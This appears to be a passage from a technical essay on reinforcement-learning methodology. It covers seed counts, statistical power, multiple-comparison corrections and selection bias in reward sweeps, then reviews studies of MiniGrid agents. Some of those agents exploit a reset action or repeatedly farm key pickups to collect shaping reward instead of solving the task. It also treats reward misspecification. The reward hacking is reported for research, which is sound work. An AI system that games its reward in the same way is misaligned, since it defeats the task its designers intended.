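In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared five runs of an algorithm called DDPG with five more runs of the same code. *Welch's t-test*, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error and allows the groups to have different spreads, gave p = 0.031, a false alarm at the 0.05 level. They then estimated the false-alarm rate by repeatedly splitting 42 runs of one algorithm into random groups. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave a false alarm slightly more than 5 per cent of the time.

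The rate was about 10 per cent for the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed runs, with repeats allowed. This is probably because a few runs represent the full range of outcomes poorly. Three runs, for instance, allow only ten different bootstrap samples. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

Agarwal and colleagues used the bootstrap with fewer runs by pooling many tasks. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs to see how much published scores could vary. The median score across games needed 50 to 100 runs to become reliable. They recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarter of the scores and averages the rest, with a bootstrap interval computed by resampling the runs separately for each game. The interquartile mean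 has narrower intervals than the median and needs far fewer runs to detect a given improvement. A reward sweep on a single task has no other tasks to pool, so it gains less from this approach.

The interquartile mean can also hide the occasional failures that a reward sweep is meant to detect. In the ten runs from *RLDISCOVER*, it would exclude the two lowest scores, which are the two failures, and come out at about −130, as if the algorithm always succeeded. A designer who wants to know whether a reward sometimes leads to bad behaviour should report the number of failures and plot every run.

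### How many runs a comparison needs

A *rank test* (here the Mann–Whitney test) puts the scores from both settings in order and measures how unusual that order would be if the choice of setting made no difference. It does not assume that the scores follow a bell curve. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) uses it for comparisons with 50 or 100 seeds per method, because some runs crashed early and others formed several clusters.

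With very few runs, a difference between two settings can't be statistically significant, even if every score from one is higher than every score from the other. Three scores from each setting can fall into 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 arrangements. Only two of these separate the settings completely, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. The minimum falls to 2/70 (about 0.029) with four runs of each setting and 2/252 (about 0.008) with five. For one run against three, as in the convection sweep, it is 0.5.

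Cavallazzi and colleagues also compared ways of giving the agents information about the past. The median Nusselt number over three seeds was 1.801 without this information, 1.865 with a network that has memory, and 1.970 with a network that received its last four observations together. They conclude that the last option makes the final policy worse. That may be true, but a rank test comparing two groups of three runs cannot reach significance, whatever the results.

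These figures say what is possible, not what is likely. The chance that a test detects a true difference is its *power*, and researchers often aim for 80 per cent. Suppose that scores at both settings have a standard deviation of σ, the true averages differ by Δ, and each setting gets n runs. The difference between the two observed averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). It must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and it does so 80 per cent of the time if Δ is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

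n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 16(σ/Δ)²

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation therefore takes about 16 runs per setting, and detecting half of one takes about 63, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. A t-test needs one or two more runs when n is small, because it also estimates σ. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same formula to language-model training, where detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes 99 seeds per setting when the run-to-run standard deviation is 5 points.

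In the convection study, the Nusselt number has a standard deviation of about 0.15 across the default runs. Detecting a true difference of 0.063, the full range across the sweep, would take about 91 runs per setting. A setting that lost half the benefit of control would raise the Nusselt number by about 0.27, and six runs per setting would probably be enough to detect it.

A yes-or-no metric needs more runs because it discards information. *Memory or a Clock?* also records whether each agent acquired the skill within a fixed amount of training. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of seeds that acquired it takes 93 seeds, and detecting a difference of 5 points takes 369.

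Colas and colleagues recommend estimating σ from a pilot study. In their example, they ran two versions of DDPG five times each, and the averages were 3,523 and 4,905. The difference was not significant under Welch's test. From the spread of the pilot runs, they calculated that the test would miss a true difference of this size 51 per cent of the time with five runs per version, and 19 per cent with ten. With ten runs each, the test gave p = 0.0037. Their calculation counts only differences in one direction. The formula above counts both and gives about 12 runs.

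A small pilot can underestimate the standard deviation and so make the main study too small. For a difference of 0.9 standard deviations, Colas and colleagues' calculation gives 17 runs. If a pilot of five runs underestimates the standard deviation by 40 per cent, the same calculation gives only 7. They therefore recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more runs in the main study than the formula gives. By that standard, the convection study's three default runs are far too few to estimate σ reliably, and the figure of 91 is only a guide.

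Showing that a weight doesn't matter takes about as many runs as showing that it does. The experimenter has to name the largest difference that would be unimportant, then show that the true difference is smaller. If there is no true difference, an 80 per cent chance of showing this requires about 17(σ/Δ)² runs per setting, where Δ is now the largest unimportant difference. For the convection study, with a Δ of 0.1, this is about 40 runs per setting. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the weight is unimportant, since it may only mean that there were too few runs. This is one reason Agarwal and colleagues prefer to report intervals and avoid significance thresholds.

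### Twenty-five settings at once

A five-by-five grid has 25 settings, which form 25 × 24/2 = 300 pairs. If all 25 settings are equally good and the experimenter tests every pair at the 5 per cent level, about 15 pairs will appear to differ. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. A pair then counts as different only if its p-value is below 0.05/300, or about 0.00017.

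*Holm's correction* gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/300, the next with 0.05/299, and so on. The experimenter stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts neither that pair nor any later one as different. The chance of even one false alarm is at most 5 per cent, whether or not the tests are independent.

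For example, suppose four altered settings, each tested against the default, have p-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.300. Bonferroni's limit is 0.0125 for all of them, so only the first passes. Holm's limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three pass.

Correcting for multiple comparisons requires many more runs when there are many pairs of settings. A grid of 25 settings has 300 pairs, so a rank test needs at least eight runs per setting to reach significance, even if every run of one setting scores higher than every run of the other. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation with 80 per cent power takes about 42 runs per setting, or more than 1,000 for the grid, compared with 16 per setting without the correction. An experimenter can avoid many of the extra runs by deciding in advance which comparisons matter. Testing every setting against the default, for example,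 takes only 24 tests.

The correction for multiple comparisons should cover all the tests in a study, including those with null results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models on random rewards, reports a correction over all 290 of its tests. It also counts each training seed as one observation, however many questions the trained model answers. Likewise, 100 test episodes of one trained agent in a reward sweep count as one observation.

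### Why the best score is too high

Many designers run a sweep only to pick the best setting, without making formal comparisons. Selection bias then inflates the chosen setting's score by an amount that depends on the number of settings and the noise in their scores.

In the simplest case, two equally good settings have observed averages A and B. The larger average is (A + B)/2 + |A − B|/2. The first term is correct on average and the second is never negative, so the winner's score is too high on average. For normally distributed noise, the expected excess is 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard errors.

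With k equally good settings, the winner is below a given level only if all k are. If Φ(x) is the probability that one setting lies less than x standard errors above the truth, the probability for the winner is Φ(x)^k. The average of this distribution is the expected excess:

| Equally good settings | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.97 | 2.51 |

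The standard error of an average of n runs is σ/√n. With 25 settings and five runs each, the winner's score is therefore too high by 1.97/√5, or about 0.88 standard deviations. With three runs each, it is too high by 1.14 standard deviations. The winner can then appear to beat a default setting scored in a separate experiment, even if no setting in the grid is better than the default.

The winning setting's average overstates its true performance by less when that setting is far better than the others, because it would win without luck. When some settings vary more between seeds than others, the variable ones are more likely to produce the top average, so a designer who picks the best score from a few seeds may choose an unreliable reward.

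*RLDISCOVER* measured the effect by retesting its winning algorithms. Their scores fell on seven of nine tasks and rose on the other two. Picking the best seeds has the same effect as picking the best settings. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers who select which seeds to report may be making multiple comparisons without realising it. On Atari, Agarwal and colleagues found that part of one algorithm's reported lead came from scoring it by a maximum instead of its final performance.

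### Repeating the finalists on fresh seeds

Fresh seeds remove this excess. Patterson and colleagues recommend sweeping the settings, checking that the best one isn't at the edge of the range, and then rerunning that setting.

Suppose a designer can do 200 runs to compare 25 settings. One plan is to give each setting eight runs. Another is to give each setting three runs, 75 in total, and then give the five that score best 25 new runs each. The table compares the two plans, assuming that scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation at every setting. In the last row, one setting is one standard deviation better than the other 24, which are equally good.

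| | Eight runs for every setting | Three runs each, then 25 for the best five |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the winner's score | 0.35σ | 0.20σ |
| Expected excess if all settings are equal | 0.69σ | 0.23σ |
| Chance of picking the truly best setting | 78% | 79% |

The staged plan gives a much better estimate of the winner's performance, but it is no better at finding the best setting, because the first three runs will eliminate that setting about one time in five. The remaining overestimate of 0.23σ comes from choosing among the five finalists, and a final set of fresh runs for the winner alone would remove it. These figures hold only if the final score excludes the first three runs.

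*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) first compared five methods with three seeds each, then added six more seeds and averaged all nine. Some of the advantages of its own method were not statistically significant. The nine-seed averages are clearly better than the three-seed ones, but they still include the three runs that suggested the conclusions.

A designer who suspects a misspecified reward should repeat the finalists, the settings around a sudden change, and the worst setting, whose score may be due to a single unlucky seed.

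### Shared seeds and trends

Using the same seeds at every setting allows a *paired* comparison, in which the experimenter subtracts one setting's score from the other's for each seed and tests the differences. If the scores at the two settings have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the number of seeds needed falls from 16(σ/Δ)² to 16(1 − ρ)(σ/Δ)². A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of seeds, but pairing doesn't reduce it if the scores are uncorrelated.

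Pairing helps when the seed determines something that makes the task easier or harder at both settings, such as the map or the starting position. It helps little if the seed only fixes the initial network and the agent's random moves, because two agents with different rewards soon act differently and collect different data. The experimenter can calculate ρ from the runs before deciding whether to rely on pairing.

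A paired test can also be weaker than an unpaired one when there are very few seeds. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses a paired permutation test, which compares the observed total difference with the totals obtained by randomly assigning a plus or minus sign to each seed's difference. Five seeds allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The test therefore needs at least six seeds to reach significance at the 0.05 level, whereas an unpaired rank test can reach it with four per setting.

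Fitting a trend across settings can also reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a sweep tries five values of a weight, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with five runs at each. Comparing two neighbouring settings directly estimates their difference with a standard error of 0.63σ. If the true scores lie on a straight line, fitting that line to all 25 runs estimates the same difference with a standard error of 0.14σ. The direct comparison would need 20 times as many runs per setting to match this. Testing the line's slope also replaces ten pairwise tests with one.

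In the convection study, fitting a line to the three roughness values and estimating the spread from the default seeds gives a p-value of about 0.035. This is reasonable evidence from very few runs, but it assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same spread at every weight.

A straight line can fit a task metric badly. The vacuum cleaner's score jumps from zero to the maximum when the penalty passes 0.6, and a fitted line would show this jump as a gentle slope. A fitted line is safer for the total of the penalised feature, which should only fall as its weight rises. Even then, an experimenter should plot the individual runs over the line.

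### When more seeds cost too much

Many researchers lack the computing power for this many runs. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor. Each run of the convection study takes more than 50 million steps of the fluid simulation, so 91 runs at each of its five settings are not feasible.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, partly supports the objection. It ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On average, the uncertainty interval narrowed from about 90 per cent with two seeds to 40 with three and 22 with five, and the paper concludes that further seeds help little on most tasks. But with three seeds, the order of the methods was still unclear for most of training. On two tasks, three runs happened to give similar results and therefore a narrow interval, which the next 17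 runs contradicted. Ten seeds reduced the interval to about 5 per cent on the easiest tasks but only to 30 per cent on the hardest.

Five seeds are a sensible minimum for finding large effects, such as a setting at which agents never learn the task. They are too few to rank settings that differ by half a standard deviation, and a designer who can't run more should report such settings as tied. Often a tie is enough, because either setting will do. A coarser grid also allows more runs per setting. Nine settings with eight runs each take 72 runs, slightly fewer than the 75 needed for 25 settings with three runs each.

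The choice of measure can reduce the number of runs needed even further. Raising the roughness weight tenfold lowered roughness by more than five standard deviations, a difference that two or three runs per setting would detect. The Nusselt numbers from the same runs can't show whether the weight affects heat transport. A designer who records each penalised quantity separately can learn from a few runs whether its weight is changing the agents' behaviour, and use larger samples only to test whether that change affects the task.

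## MiniGrid agents with a reset action: what a sweep finds and what a search misses

Two single-author preprints from November 2026 report a change to a reward with effects so large that 20 runs per setting are enough to establish them. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gave agents an action that satisfies the needs behind their reward without bringing them closer to the goal, then swept the penalty for using it. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used an automatic search to choose the reward and added the same action only afterwards.

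Both studies use MiniGrid, a collection of small gridworld tasks whose layout varies between episodes. In DoorKey-8x8, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridorS3R1, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of the grid. It receives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T for succeeding at step t, where T is the step limit, and no other reward, so an agent that acts at random rarely gets any.

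### A reward that pays for relief

Metoyer added a second reward, based on a model of animal learning, to help the agent. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines an animal's *drive* as the distance between its internal state and an ideal state, and reward as the reduction in drive. In this model, food is rewarding because it makes the animal less hungry.

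Metoyer's agent has three needs (to explore, to grasp and to open), each between 0 and 1 and each starting at 0.5. Every need grows by g per step. A new view lowers the first by 0.1, picking up an object lowers the second by 1, and opening, closing or unlocking a door lowers the third by 1. The drive D is the sum of the squared needs, and the reward for step t is

r_t = D_t − D_{t+1}

The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. With g = 1/160, an agent that does nothing useful on its first step loses about 0.019, because its needs have grown. Picking up the key early in the episode earns about 0.25.

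An agent cannot collect more than 0.75 of this reward in an episode, whatever it does. Without discounting, the sum is (D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T). The drives in between cancel, as the potentials do in shaping, which leaves D₀ − D_T, and D_T is never negative. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk over a hill, where only the heights of the two end points affect the total. With a discount factor γ, the two appearances of D_t carry the weights −γ^{t−1} and +γ^t, which leaves

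G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^{T−2}D_{T−1}) − γ^{T−1}D_T ≤ D₀

The drive reward resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. With the potential Φ = −D, shaping would give D_t − γD_{t+1}, so the drive reward is lower by (1 − γ)D_{t+1} at each step. At γ = 0.99, that is a penalty of 1 per cent of the remaining drive. Bahrpeyma also notes that the leftover term in shaping must not depend on the agent's actions, but the drive at the end of the episode does. The drive reward can therefore change the optimal policy, and Metoyer had to check separately whether it does.

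### An action that resets the needs

MiniGrid agents have a seventh action, "done", which normally does nothing in these tasks. In half of the main experiments, Metoyer made it set all three needs to zero. The first press can earn the whole 0.75. Later presses mostly recover the reward lost as the needs grew since the last one. At g = 1/160, for example, the drive rises to 0.03 in the 16 steps after a press, and the next press recovers that 0.03.

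Metoyer trained agents with PPO for 2 million steps each, with 20 seeds per setting. PPO learns from *advantages*, estimates of how much better an action turned out than expected. Many implementations rescale the advantages in each small batch to the same spread, and Metoyer trained DoorKey agents with and without this normalization. An agent counted as solving the task if it succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes over the last tenth of training.

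| Task, growth per step, normalization | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160, on | 20/20 | 1/20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160, off | 20/20 | 0/20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, on | 11/20 | 1/20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, off | 20/20 | 0/20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160, on | 20/20 | 0/20 |

In DoorKey, 71 of 80 agents trained with the drive reward at a growth of 1/160 solved the task when they had no reset action, and 2 of 80 did when they had one. With normalization on, agents trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 seeds. The drive reward therefore helped substantially without the reset, but with the reset it was worse than no extra reward.

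### Checking that solving pays more

These results would fit a misspecified reward, under which an agent earns the most return by satisfying its needs and ignoring the goal. This is easy to test because the drive reward is capped. A failed episode earns nothing from the task, so its total return is at most 0.75. If any route to the goal earns more than that, the optimal policy for that layout must solve the task.

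The DoorKey layouts that Metoyer checked require up to 26 steps. An agent that presses once and then takes a 26-step route reaches the goal on step 27. If its needs did not grow, it would earn 0.75 from the press and 0.962 × 0.99²⁶ = 0.741 from the goal, or 1.49 in total.

Metoyer repeated this comparison with growing needs on 200 layouts of each task, searching the real environment exhaustively for the shortest solution. At every growth rate used with the reset action, the best route tested on each layout earned at least 1.46. The trained agents with the reset averaged between 0.69 and 0.72 on the DoorKey layouts, less than half as much.

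Agents without the reset had more trouble passing the check when their needs grew quickly. At a growth rate of 1/20 per step, the shortest DoorKey route earned 0.75 or less on 35 of the 200 layouts. An agent can relieve the grasp need a second time by dropping the key once along the way and picking it up again, and with this detour the lowest return on any layout was 0.966. At that rate, solving the task still earns more than failing, but the best route found includes behaviour the designer didn't intend.

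Metoyer devised the check after all the experiments had finished, and it compares agents that see only part of the grid with routes planned from a full map. The agents trained without the reset offer a comparison with the same limited view, though this calculation is not in the paper. An agent doesn't have to press "done", so a policy that never presses it earns the same return whether or not the reset is available. At 1/160 with normalization on, the agents without the reset almost never pressed it and typically solved DoorKey in about 20 steps. At that speed, the goal alone is worth 0.80 after discounting, which is already above the cap on a failed episode, and the agent also gets the relief of picking up the key and opening the door. The agents with the reset could therefore have followed such a policy with the view they had, but they failed to learn it.

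### What the agents learned instead

The agents with the reset action acted close to randomly instead of learning to press it all the time. In DoorKey, they picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. A random policy chooses each of the seven actions on 14 per cent of steps. The agents chose "done" on 6 or 10 per cent of steps at growth of 1/160, depending on normalization, and on 27 or 19 per cent at 1/40.

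Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that a nearly random policy already collects most of the cap, so an agent would earn little more drive reward by changing. A rough calculation supports this. At growth of 1/160, an agent that chooses among all seven actions at random first presses after about six other moves, and then every seven steps on average. Ignoring relief from any other event, its discounted drive reward is about 0.69, or 92 per cent of the cap. The trained agents earned 0.69 to 0.71. At 1/40, the same calculation gives about 0.55, so an agent gains more there by pressing more often than chance, as the trained agents did.

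The second half of Metoyer's explanation is that each press brings an immediate reward while agents rarely reach the goal, so presses set the scale of the normalized advantages and outweigh the occasional success. This part can't be tested with the data, because although agents with the reset also failed with normalization off, so did all 20 agents trained on the task reward alone.

Of the 80 DoorKey agents with the reset, 79 reached the goal at least once, and half had done so within about 27,000 of their 2 million steps, so exploration was not the main obstacle. Berseth's comparison of a policy with the best experience from its own training would therefore show a large gap here, unlike in the grid with the +5 pit.

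Agents can also fail to learn under a reward guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained PPO agents on MiniGrid crossing tasks with potential-based shaping. The potential was the negative distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance. When they measured distance along the open path, agents took less training to learn to cross lava than they did without shaping. When they measured it in a straight line, shaping brought no clear benefit and more than doubled lava deaths early in training.

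The rule that terminal states have zero potential contributes to such deaths. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Shaping doesn't make dying optimal, but an agent early in training encounters the 0.5 reward first. In a version without lava and with a smaller field of view, some agents with the path-based potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task.

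### Sweeping the growth of the needs

Even without the reset, some DoorKey agents found another way to neglect the goal. They picked up the key, dropped it and picked it up again for the rest of the episode, which Metoyer calls *farming*. Faster growth made this more common (all with normalization on):

| Growth per step | 1/640 | 1/160 | 1/80 | 1/60 | 1/40 | 1/30 | 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
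| Agents that farm | 0/20 | 0/20 | 0/10 | 4/20 | 9/20 | 18/20 | 9/10 |

(Metoyer repeated the run at 1/40 on fresh seeds and again found 9 of 20. The count at 1/20 uses a stricter definition adopted later; under the original one, all ten farmed.)

Farming gives a low return at every rate in the table because it keeps one need low while the other two rise almost to their maximum. On the 200 layouts, the highest return from any farmer's failed episode at 1/20 was −0.535, while the best solving route returned at least 0.966. Task success alone, however, makes the optimal policy seem to switch from solving to farming at about 1/40, as in the vacuum cleaner's sweep.

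Value iteration on a simplified 7 × 5 grid gives an optimal policy that goes to the goal at every growth rate tested up to 1/4 and cycles only at 1/2. The learner's behaviour changes at a growth rate at least ten times lower, though the figures from the simplified grid are only a guide because it leaves out the explore need.

Changing the learner supports the same conclusion. With normalization off, none of the 20 agents at 1/40 farmed, although the reward was the same. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but nearly all of them later stopped. All of the agents solved the task, whatever the growth rate.

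Metoyer also trained DoorKey agents with an uncapped reward that gives a fixed bonus for every pickup and door change. With normalization off, all 20 agents exploited this bonus. They picked up objects about 297 times per episode and collected 77 in bonuses, whereas reaching the goal earns at most 1, so here the reward itself is misspecified.

### Sweeping the price of a press

With the reset available again, Metoyer charged agents for every press. All of these runs use DoorKey with growth of 1/160 and normalization on.

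| Price per press | Solved | Presses, share of steps | Success averaged over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/20 | 6.1% | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 3/20 | 4.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 20/20 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 20/20 | 0.0% | 0.82 |
| No reset action | 20/20 | 0.0% | 0.90 |

Sweeping the penalty for each press is a useful diagnostic because the penalty is an ordinary reward weight. An optimal agent's expected number of presses cannot rise as the penalty increases, and the threshold at which it stops pressing shows how much a press is worth to it. On the small grid, value iteration gives a threshold of 0.0114 for growth of 1/160 and 0.035 for growth of 1/40. The optimal policy reaches the goal at every penalty. Below the threshold, it presses once on the way when growth is 1/160 and up to twice when growth is 1/40.

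Solving was already optimal before the jump from 3 solved seeds to 20, so the jump shows how large the penalty on the exploit has to be before this learner can learn the task. Metoyer points out that the threshold of 0.0114 lies between the penalties on either side of the jump, 0.01 and 0.1. That fits the idea that PPO recovers once pressing is no longer optimal, but the interval is wide enough for other explanations.

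One explanation follows from the random agent above, again by a calculation that is not in the paper. The agent presses on one step in seven, so a penalty of c per press lowers its discounted return by about 14.3c. A penalty of 0.01 lowers the return from 0.69 to 0.55. A penalty of 0.1 lowers it to −0.74, which gives the agent a strong reason to change. The agent breaks even at a penalty of about 0.05. Testing penalties of 0.02 and 0.03 would help separate the explanations, because at those values the small grid's optimal policy no longer presses but a random agent still has a positive return. Metoyer did not sweep the penalty at growth of 1/40, so no trained agents are available to compare with the threshold of 0.035.

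A press is also worth more in DoorKey than in the small grid, because the first press in DoorKey relieves three needs and the small grid models only two.

### Which predictions failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before training. This practice, called *pre-registration*, prevents a researcher from presenting a surprising result as expected. The first study had one exploratory round and four with registered predictions. From the third round on, Metoyer recorded a cryptographic hash of each prediction file. Anyone can check that a published file matches its hash, but no outside service recorded when the files were written, so Metoyer is the only source for those times.

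The 94 registered predictions and tests fall into 23 hypotheses, of which 9 failed. Metoyer's formula combined growth, discount factor and bonus size to predict how many agents would farm. It implied that at most two in ten would farm if the discount factor were lowered to 0.95, but seven did. Metoyer also hypothesized that agents start farming before they have found the goal and then can't escape. Starting some agents near the goal early in training should have prevented this, but 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without the change. Metoyer also wrongly expected that only 3 of 20 agents would solve the task at a penalty of 0.1, when all 20 did, and that farming would appear in KeyCorridor.

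Some labels were also poor measures. An agent was labeled as farming if it made more than five repeats per episode. In a control experiment that rewarded each event only once, all ten agents met this rule, but replays showed that they were prolonging their episodes rather than repeating an event for reward. Counts per episode are misleading when failed episodes last 30 times as long as successful ones. Metoyer's label for frequent pressers also requires more than five presses of "done" per episode, so it would include a random agent, which presses "done" about 91 times in 640 steps.

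Most of the failed hypotheses were about why agents misbehave or which conditions make it worse. The reset action stopped agents from solving the task in both DoorKey and KeyCorridor, as predicted.

### A search over twelve parameters

In the first study, the designer chose the needs by hand. In the second, Metoyer asked whether searching for the reward that trains the best agents, following Singh and colleagues, would avoid the failure. The search used four events that make sense in any MiniGrid task: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and toggling a door or box. Each event has a need with three parameters: a weight between −1 and 1, the relief the event brings, and the rate at which the need refills, which can be zero. The drive is now the weighted sum of the squared needs.

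Metoyer compared two search methods. CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over the parameters, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the ones that did best. It ran for 12 generations of 10 candidates, while random search drew 120 candidates independently. Each candidate trained agents on two tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup, with three seeds per task, and its score was the success rate averaged over all of training. Metoyer then retrained the best three candidates from each method on ten fresh seeds per task. The 1,560 runs, 1,440 for the search and 120 for the finalists, cost about $22 in cloud computing.

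The pre-registration is stronger here because Metoyer published the search protocol and all the final tests in a public repository on 28 October 2026, before the first search run. GitHub's records show the time.

### The finalists on fresh seeds

| Finalist | Search score (3 seeds per task) | Fresh score (10 seeds per task) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES 113 | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
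| CMA-ES 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random 57 | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

All three CMA-ES finalists scored higher than all three random-search finalists during the search, but lower on fresh seeds. Selection bias would explain why the CMA-ES scores fell but, as Metoyer notes, not why the random-search scores rose. The two groups were also tested on different fresh seeds, so the random-search finalists may have had easier ones. Identical seeds gave slightly different results on different processors, which adds noise. Metoyer tested none of these explanations.

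Shared seeds may also have contributed. All ten candidates in a CMA-ES generation used the same seeds, and finalists 92 and 94 came from the same generation, so a lucky set of seeds would have raised both scores.

Little of the reversal lasted in a later experiment. Metoyer took the finalist from each method that had scored best on fresh seeds, CMA-ES 113 and Random 57, and trained both on the same 20 new seeds. Averaging the published scores for the two training tasks gives 0.593 for the CMA-ES reward, barely changed from 0.596, and 0.581 for the random-search reward, down from 0.632. Neither of the registered tests found that the CMA-ES reward was better on the training tasks. Choosing the best finalists by their scores on fresh seeds had introduced some further selection bias.

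Other work has found the same weakness in small tuning experiments. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that chose hyperparameters on two of six environments, with three seeds each, and then evaluated the choices on all six with 250 seeds. The conclusions varied greatly between simulated experiments, more than when the choice used 100 seeds. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023), the best settings that DEHB found for one simple control task performed more than four times worse on unseen seeds. Adding tuning seeds helped at first, but with more than three, results on the test seeds were often worse because the search became harder.

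Random search may have done about as well because only a few choices mattered. Across all candidates, scores tended to be higher when the weights on pickups and toggles were positive and the needs for these events never refilled. A random candidate has an even chance of getting each of these four choices right, so about one in sixteen, or seven or eight of the 120, gets all four right. Metoyer noticed the pattern after the search and did not test it.

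### A new task and an exploit absent from the search

Metoyer next tried the two winning rewards on KeyCorridorS3R2, a harder version of KeyCorridor that the search had not used. For comparison, other agents trained on the task reward alone, with a bonus for new views, or with the drive reward from the first study.

| Reward | Success averaged over training | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES reward | 0.457 | 4/20 |
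| Random-search reward | 0.298 | 0/20 |
| Bonus for new views | 0.064 | 0/20 |
| Task reward only | 0.004 | 0/20 |
| Drive reward from the first study | 0.768 | 20/20 |

The CMA-ES reward beat the first three alternatives in registered tests, so it was useful beyond its training tasks. The drive reward from the first study did much better still, but on KeyCorridor tasks it benefited from events Metoyer had defined by hand, which counted only picking up a key and opening the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where the drive reward used general events, agents solved 1 of 20 seeds with it and 8 with the CMA-ES reward.

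The CMA-ES reward function gives reward only for the first pickup, the first drop and the first toggle of each episode. KeyCorridorS3R2 has several closed doors, so an agent may use up its toggle reward on an ordinary door before it reaches the locked one. Metoyer offers this explanation but didn't test it. The hand-defined reward also has a door need that refills, and the experiment can't separate the effect of refilling from the effect of the choice of events.

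Finally, Metoyer retrained agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward and the free reset action. Success averaged over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of solved seeds fell from all 20 to 4. Agents trained on the task reward alone had averaged 0.286, although on different seeds. As in the first study, the agents collected almost all the drive reward, 0.637 out of a possible 0.640 per episode.

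Metoyer had predicted the collapse from the reward's parameters. Every need starts at 0.5, so resetting on the first step yields a quarter of the sum of the four weights, which is 0.640 for the CMA-ES reward. The search could not have avoided this. "Done" had no effect in its environments, so the amount a reward gave for resetting didn't affect its score. The same calculation gives 0.175 for the random-search reward, but Metoyer didn't test whether a smaller amount does less damage.

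A search can reject a reward only for failures that occur in its environments. Metoyer recommends including the exploits a designer can anticipate, along with tasks that differ more in structure than DoorKey and UnlockPickup. The search also needs a parameter that can fix the problem. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored DoorKey in the first study, but none of the twelve parameters sets such a penalty. Without it, the search could make the first press worthless only with weights that sum to zero or less, so negative weights elsewhere would have to offset the helpful ones on pickups and toggles.

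Testing a finished reward against a known exploit takes far fewer training runs than repeating the search. Metoyer's test with the reset took 40 runs, half of them without the reset for comparison, while choosing the reward took 1,560. A designer could run such a test for every shortcut on a list, but this would not detect a shortcut that nobody had thought to add.

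## Traffic, epidemic, glucose and Atari: errors a weight sweep can and cannot reveal

Metoyer's search could not reject an exploitable reward if the exploit was absent from its environments. A sweep over weights is similarly limited because it only tests rewards built from terms the designer chose. If one of those terms measures the wrong thing, the right reward may not be in the sweep.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic study of such errors in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four environments and trained agents of differing ability on them. They then scored the agents by the task metric, a second reward function that represents what the designer wants.

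In the traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with simulated human drivers, and the aim is short commutes with little acceleration. In the epidemic simulation, the agent sets the level of lockdown and must balance health, economic and political harms. The glucose agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and should keep the patient's health risk low. In the Atari game River Raid, the aim is a high score with smooth movement.

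Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error in a proxy reward. With a *wrong weight*, the proxy has the right terms in the wrong proportions. With a *wrong quantity*, it uses a different measure of what the designer cares about, such as average speed instead of commute time. With a *wrong scope*, it covers too small an area or period, such as one stretch of road.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Kind of error | Task metric fell | Sudden change |
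|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Weight | Yes | Yes |
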